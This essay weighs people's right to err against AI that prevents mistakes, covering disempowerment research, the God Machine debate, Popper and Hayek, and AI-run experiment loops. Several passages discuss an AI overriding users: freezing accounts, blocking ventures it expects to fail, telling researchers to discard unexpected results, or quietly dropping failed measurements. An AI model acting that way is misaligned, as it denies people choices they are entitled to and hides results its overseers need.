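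The rates are a poor guide to how many people AI has wronged. They can count someone who thoughtfully hands over many decisions as a case of potential disempowerment, and they miss anyone who regrets a message but never returns to tell Claude. The researchers found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actions in 0.018 percent, and they think both figures are probably underestimates. They could not follow users across conversations, and users who leave ratings may be unusual. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers cannot tell whether Claude changed, its users changed, or different people started leaving ratings.

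The ratings are more informative about delegation, where they suggest that a user's satisfaction at the time is weak evidence that she has delegated well. When false beliefs are involved, even her later satisfaction proves little. This is a problem for designs like Forethought's guardian angel that aim for the user's later endorsement.

Training alone may not correct this. Companies often train assistants with a preference model, which scores possible replies by how much people would like them. The researchers tested a standard preference model on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Picking the replies it scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering.

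### A right to choose badly

If people have a right to make their own decisions, they keep it even if they learn nothing from their mistakes. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron defended a version of this idea in his 1981 article "A Right to Do Wrong". He argued that people can have a right to do what they ought not to do, which sounds like a contradiction.

Pomona College's *Rights to Do Wrong*, a page of course notes, explains how someone can have a right to do wrong by distinguishing liberties from claim-rights. A person has a liberty to do something if she has no duty not to do it. She has a claim-right if other people owe her a duty, in this case a duty not to interfere. People can have a claim-right not to be stopped from doing wrong, even though nobody is at liberty to do it. Suppose a cook owns a thriving restaurant and refuses to help her brother pay for urgent dental work. She might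 be acting wrongly, and he is free to tell her so, but he may not take the money from her till.

This supports what Pomona College's notes call Waldron's weaker claim, that there can be a right to do wrong. His stronger claim is that there must be one. He thinks that rights are meant to protect the choices that most define a person's life, and that they would protect little of importance if they covered only morally indifferent ones.

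*Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) rejects the stronger claim. Some permissible acts are morally better than others, so people can make serious moral choices without a right to do wrong. The cook, for example, might give a tenth or a fifth of her profits to charity. People can also shape their lives by choosing between morally equal options, such as two careers. The article says caution explains the intuition that there is a right to do wrong, because wrongly interfering is riskier than wrongly holding back. *Defending the right to do wrong* sides with Waldron, arguing that living autonomously and forming one's own moral character require some protected freedom to do wrong.

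This disagreement matters for AI because a right based on caution will weaken as AI systems make fewer mistakes about when to interfere, while a right based on autonomy will not. Autonomy seems the better explanation in the cook's case, where she is risking her own savings and may be doing nothing morally wrong. Even a financial adviser with a perfect record would have no right to freeze a client's account without permission.

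The right still allows an AI to inform, question and warn the cook. She can also waive it, for example by asking on Monday for a lock on her savings until Friday. Nor does the right oblige anyone to help her, so an assistant can decline to draft the lease without violating it if she can easily get the lease drafted elsewhere. But if the same AI controls the only account she can pay from, declining to help has almost the same effect as blocking her.

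### The dignity of risk

People who work in disability care call a similar idea the dignity of risk. Robert Perske, who ran an association for children with intellectual disabilities in Omaha, described it after a study tour of Denmark and Sweden. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), whose title uses the standard term of the time, he complained that American carers had cleverly removed almost all risk from the lives of people with these disabilities by restricting where they could go, what work they did and whom they could love.

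In Stockholm, Perske found youth clubs that expected members with intellectual disabilities to get to a downtown clubroom on their own. Leaders sometimes took them to an unfamiliar part of the city and left them to find their way home, or planned a day out and then arranged to be "called away". In Örebro, he watched a 19-year-old man with Down syndrome operate a punch press that could have crushed his hand. Elsewhere in the city, deaf men with intellectual disabilities worked at heavy lathes. They could not hear when a machine was about to break, so their foreman taught them to watch for the signs.

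Perske thought overprotection held people back and made others think less of them. He tells of two teenagers at an institution who asked to help search for a lost boy in freezing woods. The staff took some time to agree, and then the teenagers found him. The staff realized only afterwards that they could have called on 75 others like them. "There can be a dehumanizing indignity in safety," he concluded. Many of his colleagues wanted people with disabilities to share in ordinary housing and work but had not applied the same reasoning to risk, as Perske did. The Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas* connects experiences like these with the later self-determination movement, which wanted people to be able to learn from their mistakes as well as their successes.

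Perske's evidence is mostly what he saw on his tour. He gives no injury rates, and he admits that the Scandinavian efforts were new and somewhat isolated. He speculates that the factory workers stayed safe partly because their foremen expected them to. He also asked only for a "fair and prudent" share of risk, suited to each person's abilities, and the foreman who taught deaf men to watch their lathes was preventing mistakes.

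Perske points out that some local governments required a special fire escape when a small group of people with disabilities moved into an ordinary house, but not when a family of the same size did. An AI that checked everyone's contracts would not single anyone out, but a choice engine might, because it tailors its help to each person's weaknesses. If it delayed the cook's payments for a week but let her neighbor's through at once, she could resent the difference even if it had assessed them both accurately. Personalized help may humiliate the people who need it, though Sunstein favors it partly because it spares those who don't.

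### The God Machine

Another argument for leaving people free is that good conduct has little moral worth if nobody can do wrong. The philosopher John Harris raised this worry about using drugs or genetic changes to make people more moral. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he preferred education, upbringing and general improvements in thinking. He quoted Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argued that virtue requires this freedom to fall.

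In 2012, Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson responded with a thought experiment about a computer they called the God Machine. It monitors everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when someone is about to decide on a grossly immoral act, such as murder, torture or rape. It then changes the person's mind within nanoseconds, without their noticing. It does not prevent petty theft, because Savulescu and Persson regard interference as bad in itself and justified only when it prevents something worse.

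Harris objected that nobody could learn from moral mistakes under such a machine. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) reply that people could still learn from lesser wrongs like tax evasion. They think that whatever someone might learn from committing murder or torture is not worth the harm. Their reply is convincing, since most people who have never killed anyone already understand why they should not.

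Persson and Savulescu also deny that the machine would make good conduct worthless. Suppose a man thinks about a quarrel and decides, for good reasons, not to hurt his rival. The machine would have stopped him had he decided otherwise, but it did nothing, so he seems to deserve as much credit as anyone else. They adapted this argument from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Harris compares the man to someone who is not free to leave a room because the door is locked, though he doesn't know it. Persson and Savulescu reply that if this person decides to stay, he still stays freely.

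In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) answers with cases in which people lose a freedom without noticing. Officials secretly cancel a man's passport, but he never tries to travel. A dying patient saves painkillers for a possible suicide, but someone swaps them for sugar pills, and the patient never takes them. The machine erases Harris's Italian while he sleeps, and he dies without trying to speak it again. Harris thinks it absurd to say that these people have lost nothing.

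Both sides may be right, because they are mostly defending different things. Frankfurt's argument concerns whether people deserve credit for what they do, while Harris's examples concern which options people have. Harris himself wrote in *How Narrow the Strait!* (2014) that "the issue is not praiseworthiness; it is liberty". Persson and Savulescu accept that their machine takes away some liberty, but they argued in a 2012 paper, quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, that any such loss "would be outweighed by the fact that there are no victims".

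*Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle* tries to state Harris's case in its strongest form. In this version, people are fully responsible only if their decisions affect what happens. Under the God Machine, the rival would survive whatever the man decided, so the man would lack an important part of moral agency. But one can reply that he is still responsible for sparing his rival, because he decided to do so before the machine had to act. Murder and torture can also destroy the victims' chance to live well, which is a strong objection to protecting freedom for the sake of human flourishing. Prisons already take away people's freedom to commit many crimes, so Harris would need to explain why the machine is worse.

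Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, questions whether the machine makes sense, given how desires and beliefs normally lead to intentions. He also argues that nobody could deserve praise for refraining from murder, since people in the thought experiment know about the machine and so know that murder is impossible. This is a reasonable reply to the Frankfurt argument, but the loss seems small. People rarely get much praise for not committing murder, and they could still earn it for honesty or generosity. Keeping the machine secret might preserve the praise, but its operators would then be deceiving everyone.

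Robert Sparrow's objection is harder to answer. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, he relies on Philip Pettit's theory that people are free only if nobody dominates them. Pettit imagines a slave whose master happens to be kind and never interferes with him. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Sparrow thinks the God Machine dominates everyone in the same way, even those who never have a murderous thought, because a machine that can change their minds about murder could also change their minds about anything else.

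Sparrow contrasts directly altering another person's motives with moral education. A teacher has to be able to give reasons for what she teaches, and a student may answer with better ones, but someone whose motives are altered directly has no chance to reply. Sparrow is much less worried when people alter their own motives or bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens.

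Sparrow goes too far in concluding that the machine would remove people's freedom "altogether". Police officers could also abuse their powers, but most people think courts and elections can make those powers acceptable. Persson and Savulescu suggest a similar check on the God Machine, in which an elected assembly would regularly review which acts it should prevent. But they would make some of its rules permanent, including the ban on killing innocent people, and the machine would interfere with the assembly members' decision if they were about to change one. They defend this by pointing out that democracies make terrible mistakes. But it would also leave nobody able to correct the machine if a permanent rule turned out to be badly drafted.

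The God Machine debate therefore gives little support to the idea that people must be free to do serious harm in order to be good. But it does suggest that taking away an option is a loss that needs justification, even if nobody would have used the option. Persson and Savulescu justify it by the need to protect victims of murder and torture, but if the cook's restaurant fails, most of the loss is her own. Sparrow's objection also applies to her bank. If the bank's AI can freeze her account at will, the bank has power over her even in years when it approves every payment, unless she can appeal its decisions or move her money elsewhere.

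## The case that discovery depends on error

The cook has a right to risk her savings whether or not anyone else gains from it. But other people may gain a good deal, because her restaurant would show them something about the town that nobody knows yet. People who want to protect error for the sake of discovery often say that we learn from our mistakes. That phrase covers several arguments, and most of them depend on people trying things rather than on people making avoidable mistakes.

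### Failed tests

The philosopher Karl Popper (1962) argues in *Conjectures and Refutations* that scientists have to guess and then try hard to show that the guess is wrong, because they cannot prove a theory by collecting observations that fit it. Seeing a thousand white swans, for example, does not prove that all swans are white, because a single black swan would refute the claim. Popper therefore considers every refutation a step toward the truth.

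Popper also thinks a test is worth little unless the theory could easily have failed it. His lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957) gives the example of Einstein's theory of gravitation, which predicted that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Hardly anyone would have expected this without the theory, and if astronomers had found no shift in 1919, that would have counted strongly against it. Popper contrasts Einstein with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who confidently explained the case of a child he had never met and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper's reply suggested that Adler would now count this case as further confirmation, though it had not tested his theory.

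An AI that blocked every venture it expected to fail would be in Adler's position. Its operators might count each blocked venture as a loss avoided, although none of those ventures had tested the AI's judgment.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought Popper misused the word "mistake". In *Logic of Discovery or Psychology of Research?*, he points out that people normally make a mistake at a particular time, by breaking a rule that others already know. A child who adds three and three and gets five can learn from her mistake because a teacher can show her where she went wrong. But nobody broke a rule in devising Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the center of the universe. In Kuhn's view, it was sound knowledge until problems arose that it could not solve.

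Kuhn's distinction is close to the one between avoidable mistakes and trials, and it suggests that Popper's argument needs only trials. The argument even supports preventing avoidable mistakes. Both philosophers accept that an experiment rarely refutes a theory conclusively, because the fault may lie elsewhere. Suppose the cook's theory is that the town will eat fermented food. To predict that the restaurant will survive, she must also assume that the rent is affordable. If it closes, at least one of these ideas was wrong, but the closure alone doesn't show which. If the rent would have ruined any restaurant, the next cook learns almost nothing from her failure. If an AI helps her solve the rent problem first and the restaurant still closes, the next cook learns much more about the town's tastes.

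### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about markets in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a 1968 lecture (2002 English translation). He says competition would be very wasteful if people knew in advance what customers want and who can supply it most cheaply, just as nobody would hold a race if they already knew who would win. Since people don't know these things, businesses act on guesses and learn from prices which ones were wrong. Hayek argues that the resulting disappointments are how people's plans come to fit together, so he does not regard them as a defect.

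Hayek's argument involves two kinds of knowledge, and AI affects them differently. The first kind already exists but is scattered among many people. Hayek concedes that an economy could produce more if someone could gather all of this knowledge in a computer. He meant this as an unattainable ideal, but an AI with access to the accounts of thousands of restaurants would come somewhat closer to it.

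Other knowledge does not exist until people act. Even the townspeople may not know whether they would order fermented turnips a third time. Hayek adds that much of what people know is an ability to spot opportunities, which they could not describe to a government agency and can use only once prices show what others want. An AI can therefore only estimate how the town will respond.

Hayek's argument requires that some people's expectations be disappointed, but not that the disappointment be avoidable. If every accountant in town knows that thirty seats cannot cover the rent, people in the market learn almost nothing from the cook's bankruptcy. The argument does require that a few people be free to try things most people would not, and Hayek warns that discovery will fail if the majority can stop them. A single AI system that most banks and landlords relied on could have a similar effect, even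 if nobody had voted to stop anyone.

He also admits that nobody can test the theory directly in the cases that matter, because measuring how well competition discovers facts would require knowing the facts already. He instead compares societies that use competition with those that don't, and he thinks history settles the comparison in favor of competition. This is reasonable evidence against central planning, but much weaker evidence against an AI that only advises people, since they can still compete and ignore its advice.

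Sunstein considers Hayek a hero and thinks his own approach respects Hayek's doubts about planners. He debated this in 2021 with Mario Rizzo, an economist at New York University, at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Sunstein argued that his standard, the informed and unbiased choice, keeps officials from imposing their own preferences, and that researchers can study such choices. Rizzo replied that no one is free of bias and that officials cannot reliably measure how biased anyone is. In one study he cited, 29 percent of people were biased toward having money now and 33 percent toward having it later. A policy that corrected the first group's bias could make the second group worse off.

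Personalized AI could answer part of Rizzo's objection, because it can treat the two groups differently. Sunstein's method is harder to apply when nobody has the relevant information. Researchers can explain the cook's lease to her and see what she chooses. But until somebody serves her food, they can't tell her how much the town will like it, so they can't find out what she would choose if she knew.

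### Pensions and a changing world

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus applies Hayek's argument to AI. He argues that the ability of markets and science to correct themselves is more valuable than anything they have produced so far. He calls this decentralized adaptive learning, because many people respond separately to what they find and nobody directs them. A default should therefore serve people now and leave them able to adapt when the world changes.

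His main example is pensions. For much of the twentieth century, many employees in Europe and the United States could expect a pension based on their salary and hardly had to plan for it. Taking what the employer offered made sense. Then the financial environment and the rules changed, workers had to plan for themselves, and the old habit became costly. Automatic enrollment in a savings plan helps them, but Koralus suspects that the earlier pensions had made people less able to adapt, and that the new default could do so again.

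Default plans often put the money into index funds, which track a broad group of listed companies. Koralus mentions worries that too much passive investment could make markets less stable or the economy less innovative. Index funds could also do badly if privately owned AI companies came to dominate the economy. He offers these as examples of how a good default might go bad, not as predictions.

An AI adviser could have this effect on far more decisions than a pension plan does. People who follow its advice will rarely try the options that its model of the world ranks low, so they are less likely to notice if the model is wrong or out of date. Personalization makes errors harder to spot, since people who receive different advice have little to compare. Systems trained on the same data may also make the same errors, so a second opinion from another AI may not help much.

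This is a plausible worry, but Koralus gives no evidence that people who had to choose their own pensions adapted any better. Many may have chosen worse. His argument also depends more on variety than on mistakes. Rizzo reports that after eight years, workers whose firms had enrolled them automatically had offset 40 percent more of their retirement savings with loans and withdrawals than workers who had opted in. Researchers could discover this weakness by comparing people who had joined in different ways, without anyone having to choose a bad pension.

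### Lucky accidents

Penicillin is the usual example of a discovery that came from a mistake. In the summer of 1928, Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, went on holiday and left some plates of staphylococcus bacteria on his bench. When he returned in September, mold was growing on one of them and the bacteria near it were dissolving. The mold probably came from a laboratory downstairs where a colleague was growing molds, rather than through an open window, as in popular versions of the story.

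The contamination was an accident, and stricter housekeeping might have prevented it. But moldy plates were a common nuisance, and nobody learned anything from most of them. Fleming had discovered lysozyme, an enzyme that dissolves some bacteria, several years earlier, so he was unusually well prepared to see why this plate was interesting. He published his findings in 1929 but could not purify the substance. About a decade later, Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and Norman Heatley at Oxford produced enough to test it on mice and then on patients. The first patient they treated for an infection, a policeman, improved until the supply ran out, and then died. His treatment failed, but it was part of the deliberate program of trials that turned Fleming's observation into a medicine.

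Ohid Yaqub, who studies science policy, classifies lucky discoveries in his 2018 article *Serendipity* by whether the researchers were looking for something in particular and whether they solved the problem they had in mind or a different one. He also describes error as one of four ways these discoveries come about, along with theory, observant researchers and networks of people. Even an error helps only if someone notices what is odd about the result.

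The physician Lewis Thomas argued that mistakes can lead to discoveries in his essay *To Err Is Human*, which long predates the patient-safety report of the same name. In a good laboratory, he wrote, almost everything goes by the book until somebody uses the wrong buffer or misreads the protocol. The results look wrong, and the interesting work can begin if the researcher takes them seriously. These are avoidable mistakes, unlike Popper's refutations and Hayek's disappointed businesses, and a careful AI assistant would catch most of them.

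An AI that eliminated slips from every laboratory would probably prevent a few discoveries. The number is hard to estimate, because people retell the story of Fleming's contaminated plate and forget the thousands of others that researchers threw away. The same AI would also prevent a lot of spoiled work, so researchers could run more experiments. If it were good at recognizing strange results, it might point out the next interesting plate to someone less prepared than Fleming. The greater danger for discovery is an AI that treats every unexpected result as an error and tells the researcher to discard it.

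### Machines that make mistakes

In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Alan Turing said that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. He was answering an objection based on theorems showing that no machine can correctly decide, for every statement in certain formal systems, whether it is provable. A machine that never gives a wrong answer must therefore sometimes give no answer. Turing replied that the theorems set no such limit on a machine that is allowed to be wrong occasionally. Human mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and he asked people to be as forgiving of machines as they are of mathematicians.

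His remark supports trial and error on problems that nobody has solved, but it gives no reason to tolerate an AI that misreads a lease. It also shows that a machine can make the errors instead of a person, and that a wrong guess can do almost no harm. If a machine tries a hundred proofs and ninety-nine fail, a checker can discard the failures before anyone relies on them.

Thomas thought people make progress by choosing among alternatives, including wrong ones, but can think of only a few wrong ones by themselves. He wanted computers to supply a much longer and more interesting list of them, then pick the next one at random. This makes more sense as a way to produce ideas than as a way to choose a drug for a patient, provided that somebody tests the ideas before acting on them. If an AI suggested forty odd menus to the cook and thirty-nine were terrible, she would lose only the time it took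 to read them.

### What happens after people fail

The arguments so far explain how failure could lead to discovery, but not how often it does. Popular accounts tend to begin with people who eventually succeeded, which makes failure look more useful than it is. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) also begin *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* with Henry Ford, J.K. Rowling and Thomas Edison, but then look for people who failed and never succeeded.

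They traced 776,721 applications that 139,091 scientists submitted between 1985 and 2015 for R01 grants, a major type of grant from the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH). They also followed terrorist organizations and the founders and other innovators behind 58,111 start-ups with venture capital. They counted a start-up as a failure if it did not go public or reach a high-value merger or sale within five years of its first investment.

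In each field, the number of people or groups who failed and apparently gave up was of the same order as the number who failed and later succeeded. Both started out about equally well and typically failed about as many times in a row, so those who succeeded had not simply persisted longer. But they tended to do better on their second attempt than on their first, while the others did not clearly improve. For grants, the evidence of this improvement was fairly weak (p = 0.09). Those who later succeeded also took less and less time between attempts.

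To explain this, Yin and colleagues model each attempt as a set of components, which for a restaurant might be the site, the menu and the prices. For each component of a new attempt, a person either reuses the best version from her last *k* attempts or makes a new one, whose score is a random number between 0 and 1. If the best version scores *x*, she makes a new one with probability (1 − *x*)^α. When α is low, she often replaces components that already work. With α = 0.5, she would replace a component that scored 0.9 about 32 percent of the time.

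The model has a sharp threshold at *k* = 1/α, which is 2 in this example. Someone who draws only on her latest attempt soon stops improving, because she keeps losing good components before she can build on them. If she draws on her last three, she improves as fast in the long run as someone who remembers every failure. In this model, people get stuck because they change too much between attempts, not because they work less.

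These results are evidence against the idea that failure teaches by itself. They are weaker evidence on whether it teaches at all, because the researchers grouped people by outcome. Those whose second attempt was better may have had more talent or better advisers, though their first attempt did not show it.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) came closer to isolating the effect of failure by comparing 623 junior scientists who narrowly missed an R01 grant with 561 who narrowly won one. The two groups had similar prior records. Over the next five years, 16.1 percent of the papers by those who missed and stayed active at the NIH were among the most cited 5 percent in their field, compared with 13.3 percent for the winners. But a near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points.

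Survivorship could produce such a gap even if nobody learned anything. Suppose each group has ten scientists who publish equally often, five with a 20 percent rate of highly cited papers and five with a 10 percent rate. Each group averages 15 percent. If rejection drives two of the weaker scientists out of the near-miss group, the remaining eight average 16.25 percent, although none has improved. Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-miss group still did better.

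A larger replication casts doubt on their explanation. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, studied 14 programs at six funders in Europe and North America. They found the same pattern among applicants near the cutoff who later reapplied, though not consistently across funders. When they included people who never reapplied, the difference near the cutoff largely disappeared. They suspect that rejected applicants are especially likely to reapply if their work is already highly cited, a bias that removing weak winners would not fully correct. In a public review for the journal eLife, one reviewer reads the results as showing an effect at only one of the six funders.

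Even the original result would not show that mistakes are useful. A scientist just below the cutoff has usually done nothing worse than one just above it, so the study measures the effect of a setback rather than a mistake. Wang and colleagues warn against deliberately creating obstacles for young scientists, since people can benefit from a setback only if they survive it. Scientists who leave will run no more NIH-funded experiments, and a cook who loses everything on a bad lease may never try a second menu.

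People also overestimate how often others recover from failure, according to 11 studies reported in *The exaggerated benefits of failure* (2024), by Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues. According to Kellogg Insight's *Why We Shouldn't Romanticize Failure* (2024), participants guessed that 58 percent of law graduates who had failed the bar exam would pass on their second try, but the true figure was 35 percent. In another study, oncology nurses who answered a two-option question incorrectly were told they were wrong. Other nurses predicted that 86 percent of them would answer correctly on a later test, but only about half did, no better than guessing. The researchers think people avoid dwelling on their own failures because it is unpleasant.

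These were avoidable mistakes with known answers, so they provide little evidence about discovery. But they weaken a common reason for letting people make such mistakes, which is that the lesson will make up for the loss.

### Where discovery still needs error

Discovery is still a reason to resist an AI that blocks everything it considers a mistake. The AI will sometimes be wrong about what is already known, and blocking people would hide those errors. If it only warns people, some will go ahead anyway, and their results can correct the AI. This argument supports letting people ignore the AI's advice, but it doesn't require the AI to withhold that advice.

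The case is harder when an attempt would lose money for the person making it but benefit others. Suppose success would be worth $300,000 to the cook, who needs $400,000 to break even. She would then lose $20,000 on average, so an AI that serves her interests should advise her not to open. But if the result would be worth $50,000 to other cooks and landlords whether she succeeds or fails, the attempt is worth $30,000 overall. Some people now make such attempts because they overestimate their chances, and good advice could discourage them.

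This is the best argument that discovery depends on avoidable mistakes, since opening the restaurant is a mistake by the cook's own standards and still a useful trial for the town. But it does not justify letting her misjudge the odds so that others can learn at her expense. The people who would benefit could offer her a cheaper lease or cover part of her losses. If that help were worth more than $20,000 to her on average, the restaurant would be a reasonable bet, and she could take it knowing the odds.

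## The case for letting AI systems do the failing

When a restaurant closes, somebody loses money, even if the cook shares the cost with landlords and other cooks. Delegated exploration would avoid much of that loss by having AI systems run the trials. It depends on getting the information from a failure without the harm. An engineer who crashes a simulated plane learns something about the design, and nobody gets hurt.

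Letting AI do the failing might settle part of the dispute. If machines' failures could lead to the same discoveries as human ones, an AI could talk people out of hopeless ventures without slowing down everyone else's learning. This offers much less to anyone who agrees with Mill that people develop judgment by choosing, since a machine's failed attempt gives people no practice. The basic idea is old, as engineers have long used wind tunnels and crash-test dummies. But AI can think up the attempts as well as run them, so it can search through thousands of ideas with very little human work.

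### How the loop works

Most systems of this kind repeatedly propose an attempt, try it, score the result, keep or discard it, and record what happened. *Evolving Towards Better Codes* (2026) describes a typical example, a search for better error-correcting codes. Such a code is a set of strings of zeros and ones. If every pair of strings differs in many positions, a receiver can still recognize the intended string after a few digits are garbled, so researchers look for codes whose closest strings differ in as many positions as possible.

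In each round, the search gives a language model an earlier program, the code it produced, and notes that include previous failures. The model writes a new program to look for a better code. The system rejects the new program if it hardly differs from the earlier one. Otherwise it runs the program once, in isolation and under a time limit, so a crash does no damage. An evaluator then checks every string in the resulting code and calculates the smallest distance exactly. An archive keeps up to 96 programs, one for each distinct code, and the results inform later proposals.

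Feeding the scores back to the model makes a large difference. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) tested this on programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different kinds of traffic. Each run allowed a language model 64 proposals. When the model worked from the prompt alone, the best score barely improved after the first few proposals. When it wrote 16 programs and then modified the better ones over 12 rounds, the best score kept rising. Across seven configurations with ten runs each, the model made 4,480 proposals, and each run returned only its best program. The other 4,410 programs used some computing time but disrupted no phone calls.

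Newer systems also try to fail earlier, when failure wastes less. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) runs quick tests to weed out flawed programs before a resource-intensive experiment, and the agents in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) can design small experiments before they submit a program for formal scoring.

A search of this kind can leave a complete record of every program, its score and the program it came from. People rarely keep such good records of their failures, though these can be useful. *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (Raccuglia et al., 2016) describes a model trained on both successful reactions and "dark" ones, the failures that chemists seldom publish, which the team collected from their laboratory's old notebooks. When they tried new ingredients, the model's suggested conditions worked 89 percent of the time, better than the chemists' usual approach.

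### Games and proofs

The loop works especially well in games. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. It began with random moves. As it played, it adjusted its neural network to predict more accurately who would win from each position and which moves a deeper search would choose. Because it learned from both sides, every game that wasn't a draw gave it a loss to learn from. It trained on about 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day some 12,000 years.

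Self-play succeeds in chess because a simulation only has to reproduce the rules, so a checkmate in training is the same as a checkmate in a tournament. The program can also start again after any blunder, which avoids the main difficulty in mathematical work on how to explore when some errors are irreversible.

Mathematics has a similar advantage, because a proof is either valid or not, and a computer can often check it. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that every month AI agents were solving several of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Claude had also proved a lower bound on the Riemann zeta function that improves on a longstanding result. The function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers.

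Anthropic adds that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where results can be checked relatively quickly. We should therefore be cautious about generalizing from the success of delegated exploration in those areas to problems like opening a restaurant, where checking is slower.

### Trials in the laboratory

Self-driving laboratories are closer to ordinary life because their trials are physical. They combine automated equipment with software that chooses the next experiment based on previous results. A laboratory cannot misrepresent the world as a simulation can, but its failures have worse consequences. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command to a machine can break equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger someone, whereas a false sentence is merely undesirable. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) adds that results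 are often noisy and arrive late.

Noise makes it harder to tell what has failed. In a log from *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an AI agent was measuring the yield of a reaction that its optimization software had suggested. The measurement failed a quality check because a peak in the data was too wide, at 0.2782 parts per million. On the second attempt, the peak was 0.2152 wide, still slightly over the limit. The operator asked for a third attempt, and the agent set it up so that the software would receive the yield only if the measurement passed.

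The check here assessed measurement quality rather than yield, so the experiment was not simply repeated until it gave a pleasing answer, which would be bad science. The log also included the failed attempts, so others could see how many there had been. An AI that quietly discarded them would remove much of the information that delegated exploration is supposed to preserve.

Protein design better shows how many failures such a search can involve. Anthropic had two Claude models design small proteins that would stick to 15 targets, an early step in making many drugs. The models ran cycles of simulated tests to pick the most promising designs, and two outside companies made and tested 1,320 of them. Of these, 966 did not stick to their targets and 354 did, a hit rate of 27 percent, which is good in a field where 10 to 15 percent is typical. For one bacterial protein, though, the companies could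 not confirm any successes among 90 designs.

None of the 966 failures harmed a patient. But sticking to a target is only the first step toward a drug, and if one of these proteins became a drug candidate, doctors would still have to test it in people. Delegation can move many failures to an earlier and cheaper stage, but it does not remove the late ones, which are usually the most harmful.

### A discovery with disputed credit

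In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery from a much less structured search, described in Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026). The company had asked Claude to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agent sessions searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours without human input. One agent planned and ran each task while another reviewed it. The agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

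An agent made the find outside its main line of investigation. While reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

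This search had no exact measure like the distance between two strings, so the agents had to judge what looked interesting. They may have missed something important among the thousands of candidates they passed over. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a biologist's widely shared objection that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes when someone works out what the cluster is for.

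There is also a dispute over who found the pattern. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". But Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this work but had shared some of it with Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them.

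Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he told CNN the two findings were "essentially the same", but thought it more plausible that people had guided the search more than Anthropic implied. Anthropic's technical report says that the search ran without human intervention and that the report's authors directed the later analysis. Because Mestre's work is unpublished, outsiders cannot compare the two findings.

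If people's earlier work pointed the agents toward the pattern, the agents replaced less human exploration than the announcement suggests. The dispute could also make it harder to delegate exploration to AI. Mestre says he has stopped using Claude. If other scientists do the same because they fear losing credit, AI systems will have access to fewer of the unpublished results, including failures, that could improve their searches.

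### Agents that learn from their own errors

In the searches described so far, the lessons of failure mostly stay within one project. An AI agent that corrects an error in one session may well repeat it in the next, because it starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) tried to make the lessons last in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*.

When the agent fails a task, it reviews what it did and writes up to 24 short examples of what to do instead. It then uses these examples to train an add-on about 0.02 percent the size of its own model, which stays unchanged. The agent tries the task again with the add-on and keeps the add-on in a library. When it later fails a similar task, software loads the stored add-on whose original task was most similar.

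On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 research tasks with short answers, this raised the number of successes from 64 to 92, or from 38.8 to 55.8 percent. Part of the gain came from trying again. Three attempts without lessons raised the success rate by 10.9 percentage points, compared with 17 for the full method, so the lessons seem to have added about six. Kansal and colleagues also found that lessons from easier tasks raised the success rate on harder, unseen ones by 10.5 points.

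These agents have an advantage over people because anyone can copy an add-on to another agent running the same model, while the cook cannot copy what she learned from a bad year into her brother's head. But the add-on has to suit the new task. When the researchers loaded one from a poorly matched task, the agent did worse than it would have with no add-on.

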